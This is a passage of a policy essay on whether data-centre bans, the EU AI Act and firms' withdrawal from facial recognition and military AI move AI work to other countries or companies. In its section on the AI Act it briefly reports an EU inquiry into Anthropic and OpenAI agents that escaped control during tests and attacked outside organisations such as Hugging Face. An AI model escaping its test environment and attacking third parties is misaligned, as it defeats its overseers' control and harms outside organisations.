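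Representative Rashida Tlaib's earlier bill covered federally managed land more broadly, but it did not advance in the Republican House. Senate Republicans also blocked a vote on a similar amendment from Ron Wyden, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers*. Martin Heinrich and Jared Huffman, the Democrats in line to chair the two natural-resources committees from January, both criticise the federal-land policy, according to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*. Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

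### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore offers the best evidence that a ban can push data centres across a border. In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for them because they used so much electricity and water. They used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2020, according to CNA's *Singapore puts ‘temporary pause’ on new data centres*. By the time the pause ended in 2022, developers had turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, and to the Indonesian island of Batam. The Straits Times' *Singapore unlikely to draw large-scale data centre investments despite added capacity* calls this a "rapid migration". AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Johor's gain from the moratorium at $35 billion.

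That figure probably overstates the pause's effect. Singapore had approved 768 MW over about five years, or roughly 150 MW a year, so a three-year pause at that pace would have prevented about 460 MW. Johor's data centre capacity has grown from 10 MW to 2.1 GW in half a decade, according to the researcher James Chai, quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *Can't cook or shower*. If all that growth were leakage from Singapore, it would equal about 450 per cent of the capacity the pause prevented.

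Relocation alone can't explain a growth rate that high. The worldwide AI boom and lower costs also contributed. Building in Malaysia costs about $7 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million in Singapore, according to a JPMorgan estimate in Gupta's *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status*. The pause may have started a cluster that then grew because building there was cheap.

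Singapore is also an imperfect model for the United States. Officials imposed the pause to save land and power, not under pressure from protests. A developer blocked in Singapore has to leave the country to find another site, whereas one blocked in an American state can try the other 49 first.

### How much capacity is abroad

The table compares foreign capacity with Goldman Sachs' figures for American data centres, using 31 GW (2025) for existing capacity and 66 GW (the 2027 forecast) for planned capacity.

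| Location | What the figure covers | Capacity | Share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | Existing, 2026 | 2.1 GW | 7% |
| Batam | Estimate from 2024 | 0.3 GW | 1% |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil together | Operating, 2026 | 5.5 GW | 18% |
| Johor | Planned total | 7 GW | 11% |
| Malaysia | Power contracts signed by June 2026 | 8.4 GW | 13% |
| Abu Dhabi (Stargate UAE) | Planned | 1 GW | 2% |

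The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* gives the five-country total and the Malaysian contracts, and the property consultancy JLL describes the plan for Johor. JLL says that 7 GW would be eight times Johor's current capacity, which implies that Johor has less than 900 MW today, under half of Chai's figure.

Plans are even less certain. The rating agency Fitch puts Malaysia's planned capacity at 2.5 GW, while JPMorgan puts it at nearly 13 GW, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore’s limited data centre capacity could drive more demand to Johor*. Malaysia's investment minister gave the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres as 23.5 GW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Someone could use these figures to argue either that AI is moving to Malaysia or that it isn't.

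Most of the other foreign projects have causes that predate or are unrelated to the American bans. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, before most of the bans existed. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. Google announced a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam in India that October. Kristopher Clark, an infrastructure architect, told Sunnucks about data centres serving domestic markets in India and Japan, and said that many governments want AI computing inside their own borders. He described this as new capacity rather than "capacity leaving America".

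The case for Mexico is mostly a forecast. Natan Rosengaus, whose Mexico City company builds modular data centres, thinks the country could become the natural market if projects fail in the United States. His company could benefit from that shift, and Mexico's water and electricity infrastructure is a problem.

Google and SpaceX, among others, have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where there are no local residents to object. Power is one obstacle, because the solar arrays of the International Space Station generate at most about a quarter of a megawatt, and a 100 MW data centre would need at least 400 times as much. The chips would also still be subject to national law, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves a spacecraft under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it.

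### Who controls the chips

A data centre's location determines which government can send in inspectors, cut off the electricity or seize the equipment, but not who decides what the chips are used for. If OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, its own safety rules and any pause its managers order can still apply there.

American export law also applies to chips once they are abroad. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only pre-approved companies are involved (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A data centre anywhere in the world needs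 permission to use such chips to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. This can apply even to chips already installed there, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The United States has less control over data centres abroad. American inspectors need the host government's cooperation, and in a dispute that government could demand access or threaten to cut off power. American safety law may not apply there. The Sanders moratorium would stop construction only in the United States, although its limits on AI hardware exports would close part of the gap. A law that regulated developers wherever they trained their models would close more of it.

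In the break-even sum, control affects k, the relative riskiness of the recipient. Suppose that 30 per cent of the blocked work moves to Johor. If an American company does the work there under its usual rules, and the weaker oversight makes it 1.2 times as risky as at home, 36 of the original 100 units of risk come back. If a developer three times as risky does the work instead, 90 units come back. (Both values of k are invented.)

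Johor hosts both American and Chinese companies. Companies headquartered in the United States account for about 30 per cent of Malaysia's contracted data-centre power, and the rest is "less clear", according to The Business Times. The bank Natixis estimated that over 45 per cent of operating capacity in Malaysia has Chinese owners or tenants (The Business Times' *Data centre giants in Singapore play down double whammy*). Chinese companies have been unable to import the best chips since 2022, so they rent computing there instead. If blocked American projects moved to Johor, they would compete with these tenants for power and might push some of them out.

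The US government has already shown that it can affect who uses these sites. On 24 November it blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six related entities over the suspected diversion of chips. The Straits Times reported that Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having operators told not to host or serve the blacklisted entities.

### Opposition in the places of refuge

People are now protesting in the places that took in Singapore's data centres. In February, residents of southern Johor held Malaysia's first protests over a data-centre complex. Others have complained about dust and flash floods from construction. The state has banned the designs that use the most water and requires new projects to show where their electricity will come from. Its officials say that the 19 operating data centres use only 1.05 per cent of Johor's treated water, after the state approved less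 than a third of the water they requested (The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*). Near Kuala Lumpur, a developer withdrew its application in August after more than 9,000 people signed a petition.

Dozens of Batam residents blocked the road to a data-centre park on 5 October after months of water cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Batam residents protest against data centre expansion as water shortages worsen*. Officials blamed the cuts on drought, but they had already told developers to build desalination plants. The island still has at least 16 very large projects due by 2027–28.

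Data centres also face opposition in wealthy democracies. In South Australia, Quantum DC suspended a 1,200 MW project after residents sent it 432 questions, though a councillor elsewhere in the state said he would propose offering his district instead (Infobae's *Una empresa frenó su centro de datos de IA en Australia*, 2026). More than 100 groups in 15 European countries protested on 6 and 7 November, calling for a moratorium on large data centres until governments resolve the social and environmental problems (Infobae's *Más de 100 grupos protestaron en 15 países de Europa*, 2026). Organisers in Berlin described their rally as the city's first against data centres and AI (Turki's *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush*, 2026). The Straits Times also reports opposition in Chile, parts of India and the suburbs of Tokyo.

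So far, opposition in Johor and Batam has mostly led to conditions on building there, which make it slower and more expensive but don't stop it. Developers can also move again. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that investment may shift to Thailand as Malaysia tightens its rules.

Critics of the backlash can argue that if every democracy resists data centres, the only places left to build them will be countries whose governments don't tolerate protest, such as the United Arab Emirates. A smaller share of blocked projects would then move elsewhere, but those that did would go to riskier places.

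### Delay now, relocation perhaps later

The evidence that opposition delays data centres is much stronger than the evidence that it moves them elsewhere. JLL estimates that 57 per cent of data-centre projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, with residents' objections among the causes. In Melbourne, the electricity distributor Jemena suspended new connections for a NextDC data centre because of local opposition, and the company expects no further increase in supply until the 2028 financial year.

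Moving a project abroad would also delay it. JPMorgan's analysts estimate that getting power to a new site takes about three years in Malaysia and four in Thailand, so a developer that abandoned a project in Virginia in 2026 and restarted it in Johor, Malaysia, would open it in about 2029. In 2027 and 2028, demand displaced by this year's cancellations can move abroad only to data centres that already exist or are well under way, and developers elsewhere in the United States have far more of those.

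The leakage rate could rise over time. Johor took about five years to build its present capacity, so a similar shift from the United States would become visible around 2030. If it happens, American companies' share of foreign power contracts should rise sooner. In Malaysia, that share was about 30 per cent in June 2026.

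## The EU AI Act and Europe's weak position in AI

A developer can get around a local ban on data centres by building somewhere else, but the European Union's AI Act applies to AI that companies sell or put to use in the EU, wherever they built it. Europe has a much smaller AI industry than the United States, and critics of the Act often blame the law for this.

The Act is better evidence about regulation than about public backlash, because officials and legislators created it without a popular revolt behind them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the member governments settled its terms in 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes it as the work of policymakers. Campaign groups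 wanted stricter rules, and companies and several governments wanted looser ones, but the Act never became an election issue the way data centres did in Texas and Georgia.

### What developers have to do

Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce text, audio, images or video.

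Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training reaches 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. Systemic risk means that the model's failures or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, and can argue in the notification that its model poses no such risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

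Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill would pause training at the same threshold, whereas the EU lets developers train models of any size if they do the required tests and paperwork. The Act can slow frontier AI only through the cost of compliance and the occasional order against a particular model, so it is a weak test of the claim that restrictions at home hand the lead to others.

The Commission could not punish model developers until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

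The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been "very cooperative" until then. In the requests, the office assumed that developers had used the grace period to prepare their documents and had either signed the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that helps a company show compliance, or found another way to meet the code's standards.

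In the autumn the Commission also questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents escaped control during tests and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover a model still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed, but said the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this, the Act could apply to work in a Californian laboratory before the company has sold anything.

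### The 2026 postponement

The EU has since delayed part of the law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most "high-risk" duties were originally due to apply. These duties cover AI used in fields such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts.

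| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 |
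| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. Industry had also lobbied for a delay. In mid-2025 more than thirty founders and investors signed an open letter warning that the Act would "discourage investment, and ultimately leave Europe behind", according to the start-up platform Vestbee. The signatories stood to save money from looser rules, but they also knew their own costs better than EU officials did.

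The Omnibus tightened parts of the Act while postponing others. It added the ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images, which carries fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties on frontier models stayed in place, so the postponement offers little relief to the companies whose work matters most to the race with China.

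The new deadline may encourage companies to rush high-risk systems to market. A system launched before December 2027 mostly stays outside the rules unless its maker later changes the design significantly. According to Legal 500, this applies to each type and model.

### Why moving does not escape the Act

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Paris has the same duties as one that trains it in Paris, so moving its laboratory, chips or headquarters would not change those duties.

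A developer can escape the AI Act only by giving up its European customers. A hypothetical company might have worldwide sales of €20 billion, make 15 per cent of them in the EU, and keep a fifth of its EU revenue as profit. Its maximum fine would be €600 million, and leaving would cost it the same amount in profit every year. Leaving would make sense only if the company expected to pay the maximum fine every year or if compliance cost about as much. Smaller companies have a harder choice, because a start-up with a few million euros in sales still has to pay for legal advice.

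The Act's side effects should therefore differ from those of a building ban. Some companies will release products late in Europe, remove features or stay away, and investors may prefer start-ups whose first customers are elsewhere. European Generation reports start-ups' warnings that founders will look for a more favourable jurisdiction. This is plausible because an American start-up can delay entering Europe until it can afford lawyers, while a European one usually starts with customers at home.

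If a company withholds a model from Europe but trains it anyway, Europeans lose a product and frontier AI advances as fast as before. The Act would not have stopped any dangerous work, so none would have moved to other developers, and the Act would not have given anyone the lead.

Open models create a different problem, because the Commission can't recall a model's files once a developer has published them for anyone to download and run. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. But a fine has little effect on a foreign developer with no office, staff or sales in Europe. If the Act made careful companies withdraw a model and European businesses replaced it with an unsupervised download, the replacement might well be riskier.

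### Models and investment before and after the Act

The raw figures look terrible for Europe.

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2023 | 61 | 15 | 21 (EU only) |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1bn | $9.3bn | about $19.5bn |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn |

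The 2023 model counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*. The 2024 figures, except Europe's investment, come from the *AI Index Report 2025*. The economy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* gives the 2025 investment figures and the growth rate used here to calculate Europe's 2024 investment.

The fall from 21 models to 3 coincided with the Act's entry into force in August 2024, but the timing is weak evidence that the Act caused the fall. The duties on models did not begin for another year, and the American count also fell by a third. The counts come from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose "notable" models by criteria such as technical advances and citations. Later editions of the Index revise the counts for earlier years. The 2023 figure covers only the EU, while the later ones cover Europe, which can include Britain.

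By 2025 Stanford HAI credited Europe with only two models, one from France and one from Britain, which left the EU in 2020. A single release would have changed that count by half. The tally by organisation assigns Google DeepMind's work to Google, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The investment figures are better evidence for the critics. Private investment in American AI companies grew by 160 per cent in 2025, the year the model duties began, while investment in European ones grew by 7 per cent. Subtracting the United States, China and Europe from the world totals shows that investment elsewhere roughly doubled, from about $13 billion in 2024 to about $25 billion in 2025, so the American boom alone does not explain why Europe fell behind.

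However, one year is a short period, and the duties on models applied for only the last five months of it. A few very large deals also distort the totals. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) notes that large deals can cause spikes in this series, and that the series excludes public money and companies' own spending on research and data centres.

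Europe's weakness also predates the Act. The United States raised $67.2 billion for AI in 2023, when the law was still under negotiation. According to Stanford HAI, that was 22 per cent more than in 2022, while investment fell by 14 per cent in the EU and Britain combined and by 44 per cent in China. The Commission had already published its proposal, so investors may have reacted early, but this can't explain the steeper fall in China.

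Britain, Canada and Japan have no law like the AI Act. British AI companies raised $5.9 billion in 2025, Canadian ones $4.3 billion and Japanese ones $1.1 billion. In France and Germany, where the Act applies, AI companies raised $4.4 billion and $3.9 billion. Britain's lead over France is tiny compared with the United States' lead over either country.

Computing power is harder to compare because the usual counts of data centres ignore their size. The 2026 Index lists 529 data centres in Germany and 449 in China, although China trained 30 notable models that year and Germany trained none. Based on the compute figures in the section on data-centre bans, all countries other than the United States and China together account for about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and Europe has only part of that.

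Companies still invest in Europe, though on a smaller scale than in the United States. In November 2025, three months after the Act's duties for AI models began, Google announced $6.4 billion for cloud infrastructure in Germany from 2026 to 2029. In the same week it promised $40 billion for Texas by 2027. Germany might have received more without the Act, but Texas also has more land, cheaper energy and a domestic market several times larger.

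### Products that reached Europe late

Several American AI products have reached Europe late, and the companies have usually blamed EU law. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from European users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, and said complying could weaken privacy and security. The features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch.

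In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main dispute was over the use of Europeans' posts as training data, which falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied in the EU since 2018. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU about four months late in 2023, after Ireland's data-protection authority asked for more information.

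These companies made their decisions before the AI Act entered into force, and the laws in dispute were mainly older ones about competition and personal data. The delays are therefore good evidence that EU law can postpone products, but weak evidence about the AI Act itself. British users got Bard at once, although Britain had kept nearly the same privacy law after leaving the EU. This suggests that regulators' willingness to intervene mattered as much as the text of the law.

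Companies can also use a delay to put pressure on regulators. Apple and Meta both had reasons to make European customers angry at Brussels, and outsiders can't tell how much of each delay was legally necessary.

A survey described in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* found that one-third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to meet requirements, while 60 per cent had not. The developers mostly attributed the changes to data handling and safety checks. Legislators may have wanted some of these changes, since a safety check is of little use if it never changes a product.

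### What happened after the privacy law

The GDPR has a longer record than the AI Act, and it also applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans. But the evidence on its effects predates the current AI boom, and most of the companies it affected were very different from frontier AI labs.

*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of one of its working papers, tracks monthly venture deals from 2014 to 2020. American investors' deals with American start-ups rose from about 200 a month in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals with EU start-ups fell from around 80 to 50. If the European figure had grown at the American rate, it would have reached 140.

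This pattern would fit the GDPR putting investors off. But after the GDPR, European investors made fewer deals in the United States as well as in the EU. If the law had only made European start-ups less attractive, European money should have moved to America, so something else may have reduced what these investors had to spend. These simple trends can't separate the effect of the GDPR from that of other changes in European finance.

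*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found a larger effect on apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that new app launches fell by half in the months after it took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, they estimated that the law reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

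Most of the lost apps were discontinued or never made, and there is no sign that they moved to another country. Developers anywhere could avoid the GDPR by not serving Europeans, but many small developers seem to have found their apps too unprofitable to continue. The AI Act may similarly do the most harm by keeping small European companies from starting. Those companies would probably have built applications on models made by others, so losing them would harm Europe's economy without changing who leads in frontier AI.

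The analogy has limits because documentation and testing take up a much smaller share of a large AI laboratory's budget than legal bills do of a small app developer's. A laboratory that trains a model with 10^25 operations has already spent tens of millions of dollars, while a small app developer might earn a few thousand euros a year and give up over a modest legal bill.

### Capital, energy and a divided market

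The best-known official account of Europe's weakness is *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, wrote for the Commission. He found that only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies were European, and that American developers had built about 70 per cent of the foundation models released since 2017. This gap opened before the AI Act.

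Draghi put much of the blame on a shortage of funding. European savers keep a large share of their wealth in bank deposits, and pension funds are small in many countries, so growing start-ups struggle to raise the hundreds of millions that American rivals can. AI receives nearly half of the world's venture capital, and the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) also recommends a stronger capital base.

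High electricity prices, which the Act does not affect, are a second handicap. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal to anyone choosing a site for a large training run. The single market is also not fully unified. A start-up that expands from France to Germany and Poland meets different languages, tax systems, company laws and public buyers, whereas one in California can sell to the whole United States much more easily.

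These problems were driving companies away well before the Act. Draghi found that 40 (27 per cent) of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Founders had strong financial reasons to go, and no relocation rate that high has yet been linked to the AI Act.

Draghi also criticised the GDPR and the AI Act for burdening smaller companies, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus later introduced. The evidence fits his view that regulation made an existing weakness worse. How much worse is unknown, because the Act came at about the same time as the largest investment boom in the American technology industry's history.

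Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, competes with American laboratories under the same rules. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Anthropic raised $13 billion that month, more than six times as much. Anthropic sells its models in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice, so the Act's duties on models can't explain much of the difference.

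The Act can still hurt Mistral more than Anthropic. The same compliance work takes up a larger share of Mistral's smaller budget, and Mistral can't treat the EU as an optional market. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and other European executives asked the EU in July 2025 to delay parts of the Act for two years. Mistral signed the Code anyway, and investors gave it record sums two months later. This suggests that the Act doesn't make it impossible to build models in Europe, although Mistral has not caught up with the American laboratories.

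### When companies apply EU rules everywhere

A rule that applies to every company selling in a market can also affect what those companies do in other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". A company may apply the stricter standard everywhere if that costs less than maintaining two versions of a product. Microsoft did something similar in 2018, when it extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, calls the effect a core strength of European digital policy and argues that postponing the AI Act would weaken it.

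The AI Act's spread this way should depend on the duty. Apple could leave a feature out of European iPhones because software can check where a user lives. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is different, because a laboratory normally trains one model and sells it in many countries. If it finds and fixes a weakness before the European launch, American and Japanese customers get the safer model too. A company could release the untested version elsewhere first, but it would have to explain to American customers why they had received the less safe product.

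The Omnibus postponed duties on specific uses of AI, which are the easiest for companies to comply with only in Europe. It did not change the duties on frontier models, where the Brussels effect should be strongest. Funcas' warning is therefore more convincing for recruitment software than for the models at the centre of the race with China.

This effect would work in the opposite direction from leakage. In the break-even sum, it lowers k, the relative riskiness of whoever does the work elsewhere, because developers outside Europe become more careful. Its size is uncertain, since labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies and tested for dangerous abilities before the Act required it. Large companies also do not adopt every European standard willingly. Meta, for example, refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025.

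The Brussels effect also depends on developers wanting European customers. It gives the EU some influence over American labs and over Chinese companies that sell abroad, but none over a model that a government or company keeps for use at home.

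## Facial recognition and military AI after cautious firms withdrew

Public pressure, like the Brussels effect, works only on some companies, chiefly those that care what their customers, staff and investors think of them. Protests persuaded several well-known companies to stop some of their work on facial recognition and military AI, while other companies carried on.

### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up

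Facial recognition software measures a face in one picture and looks for the same measurements in others. Police use it to identify suspects. Experiments had found that it sometimes performed poorly on darker skin, which made it a target of the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020.

Three companies responded within four days. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that his company would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition (Meyer, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, 2020). Two days later Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules (Amazon, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*). Campaigners and investors had pressed Amazon to do this for years (Business & Human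 Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*), as had its own employees (Courthouse News, 2020). On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until the country had a law governing it.

None of the firms that withdrew gave up much. Microsoft had no American police customers for facial recognition (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). IBM kept supporting its existing clients, and two months after Krishna's letter it signed a £7 million contract to help build a British police database (Biometric Update, *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*).

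In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government system that would match faces against a photo database. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM had called this kind of matching the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". The company replied that the system could not process video, so police could not use it to pick faces out of a crowd.

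Amazon made its ban indefinite in 2021, and in 2023 both Amazon and Microsoft told Wilding that their bans still stood. But Amazon's ban covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that Amazon added the words "criminal investigations" to its online terms about two weeks after the announcement. In 2024 it emerged that the FBI was using Amazon's Rekognition software to search images and videos. Amazon said this did not breach the ban, since the software has many functions that do not involve faces. The FBI declined to comment.

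Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the critics' argument himself on the day he announced the company's refusal, warning that the country and its Black citizens would not be well served if every responsible company ceded the market to those unwilling to take a stand. He proposed a national law, in which he had an interest because it would have let Microsoft sell the technology under rules it helped to shape. Congress has still not passed such a law.

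### Clearview AI and the growth of federal use

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of people from websites and social media without asking them, and sells searches of the collection. In October 2026 its lawyer told a British court that 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Because Clearview has almost no ordinary customers, a boycott would do it little harm.

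Clearview's sales to federal immigration enforcement agencies have grown since 2020. The figures below come from The Verge's *ICE just signed a contract with facial recognition company Clearview AI*, Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* and *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*, and BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* (2026).

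| Date | Buyer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | $224,000 |
| September 2024 | ICE | up to about $1.1m |
| September 2025 | ICE | up to $9.2m |
| February 2026 | Customs and Border Protection | $225,000 for one year |

The ICE contracts may cover different periods, so the 41-fold rise may overstate the growth in annual spending. ICE was also running a much larger deportation campaign in 2025 than in 2020. It said it was buying partly to identify people it believed had assaulted its officers (404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition*).

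Clearview probably owes little of this growth to the withdrawals. The *New York Times* reported in January 2020, months before the protests, that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it within a year. Its product also differs from Rekognition, which compared a suspect's face with pictures the police already held, such as an Oregon sheriff's past mug shots. Clearview supplies the pictures as well, more than 50 billion of them according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. A police force that lost Rekognition could more easily switch to NEC or Idemia, specialist companies that had sold face-matching systems to police for years.

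The three companies had very few police customers, so their withdrawal prevented very little use, and a leakage rate calculated from it would be meaningless. The evidence shows that total use rose afterwards. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches, and a year later he said two million. He had a commercial interest in reporting high figures, and there is no national register to check them against.

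Federal agents can now also scan faces in the street with ICE's phone app, Mobile Fortify. According to ICE's internal documents, people cannot decline a scan, even if they are American citizens. In June 2026 the State Department moved to buy Clearview licences for Colombia's police, according to the news listing on Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page.

The Interior Department also tried a voluntary halt. Its US Park Police stopped using Clearview in June 2020, but its Fish and Wildlife Service bought a year's subscription the same month. The department later recommended a moratorium, and in May 2024 its officials told auditors that none of its police were using facial recognition. By January 2026, its Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview in investigations. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* found no public record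 of whether or when the moratorium had ended.

### Facebook's shutdown lasted longer

In 2021 Facebook switched off the system that recognised people in its users' photographs, citing "growing societal concerns" (Tech Brew's *Meta does an about face* (2026)). It deleted more than a billion stored faceprints, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses* (2026). No other company took over the job, because nobody else had Facebook's photographs and friend lists. Websites such as PimEyes let strangers search for a face, but on a far smaller scale.

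Public opinion and legal pressure both contributed. Earlier that year, a judge had approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and Illinois users who had sued under the state's biometric data law.

Facebook, now called Meta, has since worked on a feature called NameTag that would let people wearing its smart glasses identify those around them. In June 2026 WIRED found inactive code for it in an app on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed the code the next day without explaining why. An internal memo had reportedly proposed launching the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy campaigners would be distracted. The memo suggests that Meta still fears criticism but hopes to outlast it.

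### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that uses AI to find objects of interest in drone and satellite footage. Google was an early contractor, with a contract worth an estimated $9 million, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the work, some resigned, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out building weapons (*Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026)).

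Palantir, a data-analysis company that has long worked for armies and intelligence agencies, stepped in soon afterwards. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, more than 100 times the estimated value of Google's. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the programme's targeting software had more than 20,000 users that month. It estimates about 80,000 users by 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. American forces used the software to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran.

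The Pentagon had plenty of suppliers for Maven besides Google. At least 21 companies have taken part, and one of them, ECS Federal, has led the integration of AI into the programme since 2017. Google's departure may have slowed the work for a time, though nobody has estimated by how much. The Pentagon wanted the programme to grow anyway, so the departure did not make it larger.

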